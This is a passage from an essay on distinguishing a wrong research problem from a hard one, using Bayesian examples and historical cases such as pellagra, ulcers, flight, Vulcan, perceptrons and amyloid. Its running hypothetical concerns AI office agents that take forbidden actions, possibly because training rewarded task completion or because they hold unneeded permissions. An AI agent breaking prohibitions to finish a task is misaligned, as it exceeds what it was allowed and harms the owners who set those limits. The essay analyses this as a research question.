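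Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) offers another way to separate judging from advising. It distinguishes accepting a research tradition, which means treating its theories as if they were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. It makes sense to accept the tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but it can be reasonable to pursue a younger one that has solved fewer. According to von Eckardt's summary in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), Laudan's rule is that it is rational to pursue a tradition if it is progressing faster than any rival.

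This allows a group to keep working with a framing it no longer believes, or to give a tenth of its time to a rival it does not yet believe. Von Eckardt criticizes the rule, with cognitive science as her main test case. For research agendas, an obvious weakness is that a tradition helps choose the problems by which its progress is measured. A group that splits "vague instructions" into twenty small puzzles and solves four a year has a high rate of progress. The rate is useful for comparing agendas only if it measures progress toward their shared goal.

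Laudan also broadened the idea of an anomaly. According to *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, he divided scientific problems into empirical and conceptual ones. A conceptual problem can be a contradiction within a theory, or a conflict between the theory and something else people have good reason to believe. A group can look for conceptual problems in its framing before it runs any experiments.

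### An illustrative calculation

Bayes's theorem shows how much an observation should change someone's confidence in a framing. Let $W$ mean that the framing is wrong, $R$ that it is right but the problem is hard, and $E$ that the group has made a certain observation. Then

$$P(W \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(E \mid W)\,P(W) + P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}.$$

All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that the critic and the office group agree at the start on a probability of 0.3 that the framing is wrong. They also agree that five years without a solution, meaning a method that stops the forbidden actions, has a probability of 0.9 if the framing is wrong and 0.7 if it is right. The remaining 0.1 in the first case allows for a lucky fix. After five years of failure, the probability that the framing is wrong is

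$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.36.$$

Five years of disappointment have raised the probability that the problem is wrong by only six percentage points. If each further five years of failure were equally strong evidence, the probability would reach 0.41 after ten years, 0.48 after fifteen and 0.54 after twenty. It would probably rise more slowly than this, because a right problem that has gone unsolved for fifteen years is likely to be harder than people thought, so another five years of failure would surprise its defenders less than the first five did.

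Suppose instead that the group's internal metric improves greatly while an independent count of forbidden actions stays the same. The two sides give this a probability of 0.6 if the framing is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. The result is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = 0.72.$$

A success of the wrong kind is much stronger evidence of a wrong problem than a long failure is. The likelihood ratio here is 6 for the success and about 1.3 for the failure. Multiplying the two ratios would be a mistake, because both observations include the lack of movement toward the goal.

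The group may well dispute the 0.1. It could argue that forbidden actions will fall only when agents interpret nearly every instruction correctly, just as a bridge carries no traffic until the last span is in place. The table shows how the result changes with different likelihoods and the same starting probability of 0.3.

| Probability of the observation if the framing is wrong | Probability if it is right but hard | Resulting probability that the framing is wrong |
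|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

If the group can justify 0.4, the observation proves very little. This is a good reason to write down the likelihoods before the results come in. Suppose a group predicted at the start that forbidden actions would begin to fall once its score passed 70 percent. If the score reaches 95 percent and they still haven't fallen, the group can't plausibly bring up the bridge.

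The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original likelihoods, someone who began at 0.1 ends at 0.40, and someone who began at 0.5 ends at 0.86. They still disagree, but both have moved a long way in the same direction.

It is harder to say where the 0.6 comes from. "The framing is wrong" covers every other cause of the forbidden actions, including causes that nobody has thought of. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford calls these unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly known of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence, when later research revealed very different ones that fitted it just as well. For example, the evidence available when Aristotle's mechanics dominated also supported the theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had conceived yet. Other philosophers, such as Philip Kitcher, want to see an actual rival before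 they lose confidence in a theory. Stanford's evidence also comes from the history of fundamental theories, and the causes of misbehavior in office agents may not be as hard to think of.

The calculation can make room for unconceived causes by giving them a line of their own.

| Cause of the forbidden actions | Starting probability | Probability of the observation | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
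| Agents misread vague instructions, and the problem is hard | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Training rewarded finishing tasks | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Agents hold passwords and permissions they don't need | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Something nobody has thought of | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The last three lines together give the observation a probability of 0.6 if the framing is wrong. The 0.25 in the last line is a pure guess, but replacing it with any number from 0 to 1 keeps the probability that the framing is wrong between 0.69 and 0.78.

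A group that has thought of fewer good rival formulations has to rely more on guesses about unknown causes. If it had considered only the rewards, given them a starting probability of 0.05, and put the other 0.25 on unknown causes, the same range of guesses would have produced results from 0.36 to 0.81. Looking for rival formulations therefore helps even if the group never finds them all, because the result then depends less on those guesses.

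### Five observations and their innocent explanations

The most useful observations are much more likely if the problem is wrong than if it is only hard. The five below often meet this condition, but each also has an explanation that doesn't involve the framing, which a group should rule out before it concludes that the framing is wrong.

1. The internal metric improves and the goal comes no nearer. The innocent explanation is that the framing names a real cause whose effect another cause is hiding. In O'Flaherty's town, treating fifteen households changed nothing while homes were short, though treatment could help once there were enough homes. The office group could test for this by giving some agents instructions that nobody could misread, and doing so both with the usual training and with training that does not reward finishing at any cost. If clear instructions make no difference in either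 setting, misreading is probably not the problem. If they help only under the new training, it is part of the problem. The group also has to check that its count of forbidden actions is large enough to show a fall. With four a month, a drop to three could easily be chance.

2. Each fix needs another fix. The group adds training examples for abbreviations, then for sarcasm, then for instructions that contradict each other, and each time the forbidden actions turn up somewhere else. This resembles the late years of Bohr's theory, but it can also resemble Newton's work on the planets. As Lakatos tells it, Newton began with a single point-like planet going around a fixed sun. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, turned the points into balls, and let the planets pull on one another. He knew that his early versions were false and roughly what would replace them. So the group should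 ask whether it listed the complications beforehand, and whether any of the fixes improved something it was not designed to improve.

3. Nobody would use the solution. Suppose the method works only if owners write three pages of explanation for every task. The agenda then has a conceptual problem in Laudan's sense, because it conflicts with what everyone knows about busy office workers. Two innocent explanations are that the method may become cheaper, and that its intended users may be other researchers who need it as a component. To find out, the group can name the users and give them a mock-up of a perfect result. It might hire people to write the three pages for one department, for example, and see whether the owners there would pay for the service to continue.

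4. A rival framing predicts the anomalies. This is weak evidence if someone built the rival around those same anomalies. Lakatos later accepted a test from his colleague Elie Zahar, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by which a known fact can support a theory if the theory's core was not designed to explain it. Astronomers had known of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades, but it still counted in favor of general relativity, which Einstein had designed to solve other problems. If a rival fails this test, the group can ask it for a new prediction. If training rewarded agents for finishing tasks, they should break prohibitions mainly when they can't finish otherwise, and rarely when a permitted route is just as quick.

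5. A simple method from outside the framing does as well. An engineer who has never studied how models interpret language might spend an afternoon removing unneeded passwords, and forbidden actions might fall as far as they did after five years of training. Interpretability researchers faced a similar comparison when simpler methods matched or beat sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activations as a few hopefully meaningful components. The innocent explanation is that the more ambitious method is still young. Lakatos recalls that the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, seemed to lag behind a theory without atoms for decades, until it explained Brownian motion in 1905. He wanted new programs to have some shelter from established rivals for this reason. The group should therefore compare the two methods on harder tasks, where the simple one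 may fail, and see which is still improving. It should also try them together, because if the combination works better than either alone, the engineer has found a second cause and the group's own problem may still be worth solving.

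## Historical cases in which the problem was wrong

The histories of pellagra, peptic ulcers and powered flight are less tidy than the familiar stories, in which experts work on the wrong problem until somebody finds the right one. These cases are a biased sample because they include only errors that were later corrected, but they let us compare what researchers knew at the time with what we know now.

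### Pellagra

Pellagra causes rashes, diarrhea and dementia, and it can kill. By 1912 South Carolina alone had reported 30,000 cases, about 40 percent of them fatal, according to Alfredo Morabia's history for the James Lind Library. The disease comes from a lack of niacin, a B vitamin. American doctors at first followed Italian researchers in blaming spoiled corn, but most of them soon began looking for an infection, as Marks (2003) recounts in *Epidemiologists Explain Pellagra*.

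The best evidence for an infection came from the Thompson-McFadden Pellagra Commission, a privately funded group working in Spartanburg County, South Carolina. Siler, Garrison and MacNeal, in *A consideration of certain foods and of proximity to a previous case*, reported on about 5,000 people in six mill villages. They found no consistent link between pellagra and any food, but new cases appeared almost exclusively in the same house as an earlier case or next door. The nutrition scientist McCollum, in *The Investigations Of The Robert M Thompson Commission*, adds that the commission found no case that had definitely begun in two villages with complete sewers, and that it identified the stable fly as a possible carrier. To anyone looking for a germ, this looked like steady progress, because the commission had narrowed the search to certain districts, human waste and a particular insect.

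Most of these observations were probably sound. But poor people lived in the districts with bad sanitation, and poverty also determined what they ate, as Distillations' *Joseph Goldberger's Filth Parties* (2020) explains. Neighbors who shopped at the same company store would have eaten much the same food. The commission's data could easily hide the effect of diet, because they described each family's diet and not each person's.

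Joseph Goldberger, a specialist in infectious disease at the US Public Health Service, took over its pellagra investigation in 1914. That June, Goldberger (1914), in *The Etiology of Pellagra*, pointed out that asylum inmates developed pellagra, some of them after ten or twenty years inside, but nurses and attendants did not. At the state asylum in Jackson, Mississippi, 98 people had died of pellagra in under four years. Goldberger found no cases among 126 nurses and attendants who had each worked there for between one and five years. In many asylums the staff slept on the wards, so an infection should have reached some of them. He suggested that the difference was food. Even where everyone apparently got the same meals, the staff took the best of them and could buy more.

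Much of Goldberger's evidence that asylum employees rarely got pellagra came from other doctors, several of whom had already mentioned it at a conference in 1909. One of them, Siler, reported with a colleague that no employee of an Illinois asylum had shown the disease. He then spent years investigating pellagra as an infection.

Siler's position was more reasonable than it sounds. In 1911 a commission in Illinois suggested that a diet low in animal protein might weaken the body and make it easier for a germ to grow, which would explain why well-fed nurses stayed healthy. The laboratory evidence was mixed. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* describes failed attempts to transmit pellagra to animals and human volunteers, but in 1913 a doctor in New Orleans announced that he had infected three monkeys.

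Other explanations are harder to defend. Marks describes how supporters of the infection theory explained differences between cities. They said Black residents of Spartanburg had little pellagra because segregation kept them away from white patients, while those in Nashville had a lot because they lived surrounded by white patients. Since the theory could be made to fit both results, neither gives it much support.

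Goldberger tested his idea by changing people's food and leaving their sanitation alone. In the fall of 1914, he and his colleagues began supplying two orphanages in Jackson and two wards of the Georgia State Sanitarium with more milk, meat, beans and peas, and the younger orphans also got eggs. One orphanage had sewers and the other had unscreened privies, yet pellagra had broken out in both every spring for years. Since the disease tends to return annually, the team counted how many of the previous year's patients had another attack. Goldberger, Waring and Willets (1915), in *The Prevention of Pellagra*, reported these results:

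| Place | Earlier patients on the new diet | New attacks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First orphanage | 67 | 0 | About 33 expected |
| Second orphanage | 105 | 1 | About 52 expected |
| Georgia asylum | 72 | 0 | 15 among 32 patients on other wards |

The expected numbers assume that half the children would have had another attack. This is cautious, because attacks recurred in between 58 and 76 percent of children at an orphanage in South Carolina. The asylum had comparison patients, though nobody had planned this. Morabia points out that the new diet also contained less corn, so the results could not rule out the old theory about spoiled corn. But they did show that pellagra could be prevented without changing the sewers. When the asylum patients later went back to their old diet, about 40 percent developed the disease.

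A germ that attacked only badly fed people could still explain all this, so Goldberger tried to produce pellagra in healthy men at a Mississippi prison farm that had no history of it. *Experimental Pellagra in the Human Subject Brought About by a Restricted Diet*, by Goldberger and Wheeler, describes twelve volunteers, all white men, chosen because white men seemed least susceptible. The governor promised them pardons, an offer that ethicists today would consider coercive. According to Harkness's *Prisoners and Pellagra*, the men lived from April 19, 1915 on flour, corn meal, grits, rice, syrup, pork fat and some vegetables, without milk, lean meat, eggs or legumes. One man dropped out with a prostate condition. By the end of October, six of the other eleven had pellagra.

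Some doctors talked of a Nobel Prize, while others called the experiment half-baked or accused Goldberger of faking it. MacNeal, of the Thompson-McFadden Commission, questioned the diagnoses. Lee (1916), in *Pellagra Forum*, objected that Goldberger had only starved the men until they could no longer resist disease. Another critic, in *Bread and Pellagra*, noted that the diet used to cure pellagra also helped tuberculosis patients, though nobody thought a lack of milk caused tuberculosis. This was a fair objection to inferring a cause from a cure, but it did not explain why a poor diet had produced pellagra in healthy men. *Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium* (1915) describes a medical meeting soon after the prison experiment, where one speaker argued that pellagra was not contagious, since doctors and nurses did not catch it, but also said that it was more common near unscreened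 privies.

Goldberger then tried to infect himself. On April 26, 1916, he and his assistant George Wheeler injected each other with a patient's blood, rubbed secretions from a patient's nose and throat into their own, and swallowed capsules of scabs, according to the Office of NIH History's *Goldberger and the "Pellagra Germ"*. Goldberger and fifteen associates, including his wife, took part in such trials, and none of them developed pellagra. But McCollum noted in *Attempts To Transmit Pellagra To Healthy Subjects* that the participants were presumably well fed, so the result could still fit a weak germ that attacks people with low resistance.

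By then, the argument over whether a germ caused pellagra mattered less for prevention than either side seemed to think. If the germ was everywhere and harmed only badly fed people, the remedy was still better food. The practical danger came from policies that treated pellagra as an ordinary infection. According to American Heritage's *Forgotten Plague*, Tennessee moved to isolate patients, and many hospitals turned them away.

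Identifying the right problem did not end pellagra quickly. Goldberger found that a few cents' worth of brewer's yeast could prevent the disease, and yeast helped stop an outbreak after the Mississippi flood of 1927. But most poor Southerners still lived on corn meal, molasses and salt pork. Clay, Schmick and Troesken (2017), in *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South*, put the peak in 1928, fourteen years after Goldberger's first paper, with about 230,000 cases and more than 7,000 deaths a year. Anyone who judged his framing by the number of deaths at that point would have rejected it. The biochemist Conrad Elvehjem identified niacin as the missing nutrient in 1937. Between 1942 and 1949, 28 states passed laws requiring manufacturers to enrich foods such as bread and flour, and by the 1950s pellagra had largely disappeared.

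Goldberger and his collaborator Edgar Sydenstricker, an economist who studied family incomes, also paid little attention to race and sex in framing the problem. Marks shows that about half of those who died of pellagra were Black and more than two-thirds were women. Measuring income by family could not show which family members went without meat.

### Peptic ulcers

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach acid, and often said that stress caused some people to have too much of it. The surgeon Karl Schwarz summed up the idea in 1910 as "no acid, no ulcer".

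This framing led to effective drugs. Cimetidine, which went on sale in 1976, blocks one of the signals that make the stomach release acid, and it healed most duodenal ulcers within weeks. Companies competed to raise the share of ulcers healed after four or eight weeks, and they succeeded. But patients wanted their ulcers to stay healed, and most came back within a year after treatment stopped. Doctors thought of ulcers as a chronic condition, somewhat like high blood pressure, and few took the relapses as a sign that they had misunderstood the disease. They prescribed a lower dose for years, which prevented many relapses and made this view seem right.

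In 1981, British doctors reported a more puzzling result in *The Lancet*. Duodenal ulcers healed with a bismuth compound returned less often than those healed with cimetidine. Bismuth has little effect on acid, so doctors who saw ulcers as an acid problem had no reason to expect this. Bismuth also attacks a bacterium that a pathologist in Australia had already noticed. Without knowing that, one could suppose that bismuth somehow left the lining in better condition.

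In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, saw curved bacteria on the surface of an inflamed stomach lining, and he went on finding them in other samples. Most doctors believed that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. A few researchers had reported bacteria in the stomach decades earlier, but in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked at samples from more than a thousand patients and found none. Doctors had reason to trust such a large study, but Palmer's stain probably showed the bacteria poorly.

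Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor who needed a research project, joined Warren in 1981. The next year they took samples from 100 patients who had come for a stomach examination. At first nothing grew on the culture plates, which laboratory staff threw away after two days. Then a plate stayed in the incubator over the long Easter weekend, and colonies appeared. Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper in *The Lancet* reported the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in 58 of the patients, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers and 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers.

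This did not prove that the bacteria caused ulcers, because they might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of them and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer. This experiment, the best-known part of the story, showed only that the bacteria could cause inflammation in one healthy person.

The relapse trials were much better evidence. In 1988 Marshall and his colleagues published a trial of 100 patients with duodenal ulcers, who received either cimetidine or bismuth for eight weeks, together with an antibiotic or a placebo for the first ten days. Within a year, 84 percent of healed ulcers returned in patients who still had the bacteria after treatment, compared with 21 percent in patients who had lost them. This comparison was not entirely random, since the two groups could have differed in other ways. In 1993 Enno Hentschel and his colleagues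 in Vienna avoided this problem by giving all 104 patients the same acid-reducing drug and adding antibiotics for a randomly chosen half. A year later, ulcers had returned in 8 percent of the patients who got antibiotics and 86 percent of those who got placebos.

The difference was much smaller for ulcer healing, the measure used when ulcers were treated as an acid problem. After six weeks, ulcers had healed in 92 percent of the antibiotic group and 75 percent of the placebo group. A researcher who looked only at healing would have thought of antibiotics as a useful addition to an acid drug.

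Marshall did meet resistance. In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down his proposed talk, although it accepted most of the others. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients ten years after the 1984 paper. But most of the trial evidence came late in that period, and the panel met only about a year after Hentschel's results. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

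The acid framing was right that acid helps cause most ulcers and that reducing it relieves pain and lets them heal. Doctors still prescribe an acid-reducing drug along with the antibiotics. Aspirin and similar painkillers can also cause ulcers in people who have no infection, and most infected people never get an ulcer. Acid was the right problem to work on if the goal was to heal a patient's current ulcer, but not if the goal was to let the patient stop taking pills.

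### Powered flight

Samuel Langley, an astronomer who headed the Smithsonian Institution, concentrated on getting an engine powerful enough for its weight. He wanted the machine to be stable enough to keep itself level, so that the pilot would have little to do. He did well by these standards. In 1896 two of his unpiloted steam-powered models flew over the Potomac, one for more than half a mile and the other for nearly a mile. The War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person. His assistant Charles Manly developed an engine for it that produced 52 horsepower, which was remarkable for its weight.

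Wilbur and Orville Wright made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. When Wilbur asked the Smithsonian for reading on flight in 1899, its staff sent him some of Langley's work. In a lecture to engineers in Chicago in 1901, he divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering. Once people had solved balance and steering, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

Otto Lilienthal, a German who made some two thousand glides, died in 1896 after his glider stalled and fell. He steered by shifting his body, and Wilbur Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Wilbur concluded that pilots needed stronger controls and much more practice. Historians often suggest that bicycles made this idea natural to the Wright brothers, because a bicycle falls over unless the rider keeps correcting it.

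The Wrights tested a way of twisting the wings on a kite in 1899 and flew their first full-size glider in 1900. In 1901, a larger glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur had wrongly believed that earlier researchers understood wings well enough. That fall, the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 small wing shapes. Their 1902 glider, which used the new measurements and a movable rudder, made between 700 and 1,000 glides, the longest of more than 600 feet. They waited until after these glides to design propellers and build an engine, which produced about 12 horsepower.

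Langley's machine, with Manly on board, fell into the Potomac on October 7, 1903, and again on December 8. Nine days later, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the Wrights made four flights. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Their machine weighed about as much as Langley's and had less than a quarter of the power.

The British historian Charles Gibbs-Smith distinguished "chauffeurs", who expected to drive a machine through the air, from "airmen", who wanted to learn to fly it. Historians still broadly accept that the Wrights' attention to control set them apart. But Langley's crashes are poor evidence for this view, because his machine never got far enough to need controlling. Langley blamed the catapult on his houseboat, while later historians have mostly blamed the frame, because he enlarged a successful model without making it strong enough.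 If they are right, the 1903 crashes were caused by weak construction and would have happened even if power and stability had been the right problem to work on.

Europe provides a better test. In January 1908 Henri Farman flew a one-kilometer circuit in France in an airplane with no roll control, making wide, flat, skidding turns. So a pilot could take off, and even return, with an approach much like Langley's. But when Wilbur Wright flew near Le Mans that August, banking smoothly into tight turns, French builders saw how far behind they were, and roll control soon became standard. The Wrights had flown 24 miles in a single flight in 1905, but many Europeans had refused to believe it, partly because the brothers would not show their machine to buyers before they had a contract.

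The Wrights did not have the whole problem right either. Their 1903 machine was so unstable that it was very hard to fly, and later designers restored much of the stability that Langley had wanted. The brothers' advantage was that they could test almost everything except the engine with a glider, which was cheap. Each season they could find out whether a person could stay up and steer, and in 1901 these tests exposed a mistake in how they had framed the problem. Langley's models could fly well, but they had no pilot, so he could not learn from them what a pilot would have to do.

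### What people could see at the time

In all three cases, somebody had useful evidence before the answer was known, but it usually had another reasonable explanation. The evidence became much stronger once a rival framing existed. Relapsing ulcers did not make anyone suspect bacteria, and the idea that asylum nurses stayed healthy because they ate better occurred mainly to someone who had read that beriberi had recently been traced to diet. The people who had the evidence often weren't the ones choosing the problem. Asylum doctors could see that their nurses stayed well, but a team surveying a mill village could not observe this.

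The table uses the kinds of observation introduced earlier for telling a wrong problem from a hard one. Its last column contains only hindsight.

| Case | Observation | Who had it, and when | A reasonable explanation then | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellagra | An anomaly that a rival could explain: asylum staff stayed healthy | Asylum doctors, by 1909 | Well-fed people resist infection | Staff ate more food that supplies niacin |
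| Pellagra | A simple method worked: better food prevented new attacks | Goldberger and colleagues, 1915 | Food strengthens the body against a germ | Niacin alone prevents the disease |
| Ulcers | The metric improved without the goal: ulcers healed and came back | Doctors and their patients, by the late 1970s | Ulcers are a chronic disease | Most patients relapsed because they were still infected |
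| Ulcers | An anomaly: fewer relapses after bismuth | Readers of *The Lancet*, 1981 | Bismuth leaves a healthier lining | Bismuth attacks the bacteria |
| Flight | An anomaly: an expert glider pilot lost control and died | Anyone who followed aviation, 1896 | Machines should be more stable | Pilots need effective control in every direction |
| Flight | The metric improved without the goal: models flew, but carried no pilot | Langley and his staff, 1896 to 1903 | A larger copy will fly the same way | The larger frame was too weak, and pilots needed better controls |

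## Historical cases in which the same signs pointed both ways

We can't learn from pellagra, peptic ulcers and flight how often the warning signs appear when researchers are working on the right problem. For that, we need cases in which the signs misled people, or in which people still disagree about them.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the mid-1840s, Uranus was about two arcminutes away from where astronomers' tables put it, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravity was wrong, as Friedrich Bessel had in the 1820s, according to *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014). Urbain Le Verrier wrote that he would change the law only after ruling out every other cause, in a passage quoted in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). He assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus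 and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle received Le Verrier's letter in Berlin on September 23, 1846, and found Neptune that night. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) puts the planet within one degree of Le Verrier's prediction and within ten degrees of an earlier one by John Couch Adams.

Le Verrier later tried the same idea on Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves around the Sun by 574 arcseconds a century, according to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The pull of the other planets explains all but 43 of these arcseconds. In 1859, Le Verrier published a figure of 38 for the unexplained part. He proposed that a planet, or a group of small ones, orbited inside Mercury's orbit. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, other astronomers did not doubt his work and welcomed the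 anomaly because it seemed likely to lead to a discovery.

Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, told Le Verrier that he had seen a small black disc crossing the Sun on March 26, 1859. Le Verrier believed it was a planet, which became known as Vulcan, and other astronomers reported sightings too. But *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) recounts that Le Verrier admitted Lescarbault's object was too light to explain Mercury's motion, and that later predictions of when Vulcan would appear failed. Le Verrier still believed in Vulcan when he died in 1877. During an eclipse the next year, two experienced American astronomers reported unknown objects near the Sun, but these were probably ordinary stars.

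Other astronomers tried changing the law of gravity. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance. If it weakened with the power $2+\delta$ instead, a planet's perihelion would advance by about $\delta/2$ of a revolution on every orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, and a revolution is 1,296,000 arcseconds, so an advance of 43 arcseconds requires

$$\delta \approx \frac{2 \times 43}{415 \times 1{,}296{,}000} \approx 0.00000016.$$

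Asaph Hall proposed this correction in 1894 and chose its value to fit Mercury's orbit. The corrected law would also have turned the Moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds a century, and by 1903 astronomers knew the Moon's motion well enough to rule that out.

Albert Einstein had wanted to explain Mercury's motion since 1907. An earlier version of his theory gave only 18 arcseconds, according to the University of Seville's *Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury*. That failure could have looked like a sign that he was on the wrong track, but he had the right problem and an unfinished theory. In November 1915, general relativity gave an advance per orbit of

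$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a(1-e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the length of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how elongated the orbit is. Astronomers and physicists had measured all of these for other reasons, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. The result is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 a century.

In 1860, an astronomer had good reason to think Vulcan existed. Assuming an unseen planet had led to Neptune fourteen years earlier, and nobody had a workable alternative to Newton. But Le Verrier's two predictions were not equally easy to test. Compared with its tables, Uranus had sped up until about 1822 and then slowed down, as it would if it had overtaken a slower planet farther out. This pattern pointed to one part of the sky. The discrepancy in Mercury's motion was a single steady rate, which many different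 planets could have produced. A planet half as far from the Sun, for example, would have needed roughly four times the mass. Le Verrier could not say exactly where to look, so one failed search was only weak evidence against Vulcan.

An astronomer in 1860 could have noticed this, and also that a planet heavy enough to turn Mercury's orbit should have been visible during total eclipses. These were reasons to be less sure of Vulcan, but hardly to give up Newton's law. Better evidence came later from repeated searches and from the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. According to *New effective theories of gravitation and their phenomenological consequences* (2021), Newcomb confirmed the anomaly, corrected it to 43 arcseconds, and gave strong arguments against every proposal for extra matter between Mercury and the Sun.

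Sometimes the anomaly itself is a mistake. *General relativity and cosmology* (2015) mentions that by the late nineteenth century, astronomers suspected yet another planet was disturbing Uranus. In 1993 Myles Standish showed that the remaining deviations disappeared when he used the mass of Neptune measured by Voyager 2, so explaining them required neither another planet nor a new law of gravity.

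Astronomers face a similar choice today, because galaxies move as if they contained much more matter than anyone can see. *Dark Matter* (2024) compares the options to Neptune and Vulcan and finds that no convincing change to the law of gravity yet reproduces all the observations.

### Neural networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns from examples. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

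Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that there were simple things it could not do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $t$, a perceptron would have to satisfy

$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t.$$

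The two middle conditions imply that $w_1 + w_2$ is greater than $2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $w_1 + w_2$ is also greater than $t$. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can produce weights that satisfy all the conditions.

Other theorems in the book were more damaging. For instance, to tell whether an image has an odd number of black points, a perceptron needs at least one feature detector that looks at every point. This defeats the purpose of combining many small, local observations.

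But all these proofs concerned machines with a single layer of trainable weights. A second layer makes "exclusive or" easy. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers already knew this in 1969, but they lacked a good way to train the earlier layers. Minsky and Papert expected that extra layers would not help much, but they called this an "intuitive judgment" and recommended research to test it. Many people still took the book as proof that the whole approach was a dead end, and most funding and interest went elsewhere.

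The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that this reading became the official one because of the rise of symbolic AI, not just because of the mathematics. Symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence by giving computers explicit symbols and rules, was becoming an institution with its own funding and authority, and the story that neural networks had failed helped to justify it. Researchers in the area also interpreted the results in other ways, and the official history changed when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. If Olazaran is right, the loss of interest was evidence about who had influence as well as about perceptrons.

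The revival owed much to backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error and adjusts the weight to reduce it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Enthusiasm faded again in the 1990s, when simpler methods did as well on many tasks. In 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Most AI research since then has been about neural networks.

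In 1970, there were many signs that perceptron research was solving the wrong problem. Perceptrons had fallen far short of what their proponents promised, Minsky and Papert had proved that they could not do some simple things, and symbolic programs were already solving algebra and calculus problems. A careful reader could still have asked what the proof assumed. It ruled out one method, but Rosenblatt's problem was how a machine could learn to recognize things from examples. The theorems still hold, but they turned out to have little bearing on that problem.

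The researchers who left were not necessarily foolish. A commenter on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that neural networks could not have worked twenty years earlier because the necessary hardware would have been unaffordable. If so, a researcher who needed results by 1980 was right to work on something else, but it was still a mistake to conclude that nobody should ever try again.

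### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's disease leaves two kinds of deposits in the brain, plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta and tangles of another protein, tau. According to the amyloid hypothesis, a buildup of amyloid starts the disease, and tangles, brain cell death and memory loss follow. Much of the original evidence came from families with a rare inherited form of the disease. In the 1990s scientists traced this form to mutations in three genes, all of which help produce or process amyloid (Yassine, 2026, *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*). Drug companies tried to make the brain produce less amyloid or to remove what was already there, and brain scans later let them measure their success.

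An early drug, semagacestat, blocked an enzyme that makes amyloid, but its developer stopped the trials in 2010 after patients got worse. The first antibodies against amyloid did not help patients either. Unlike later antibodies, which removed a lot of plaque, they removed little, so their failure did not test whether removing it would help.

| Antibody | People in the main trials | Effect on plaques | Effect on patients |
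|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab | 3,285 | Large reduction | Modest benefit in one trial, none in an identical one |
| Gantenerumab | 1,965 | Large reduction | No significant benefit |
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | Large reduction | 27 percent less decline in 18 months |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | Large reduction | 29 percent less decline in 18 months |
| Sabirnetug | 542 | Significant reduction | No meaningful benefit |

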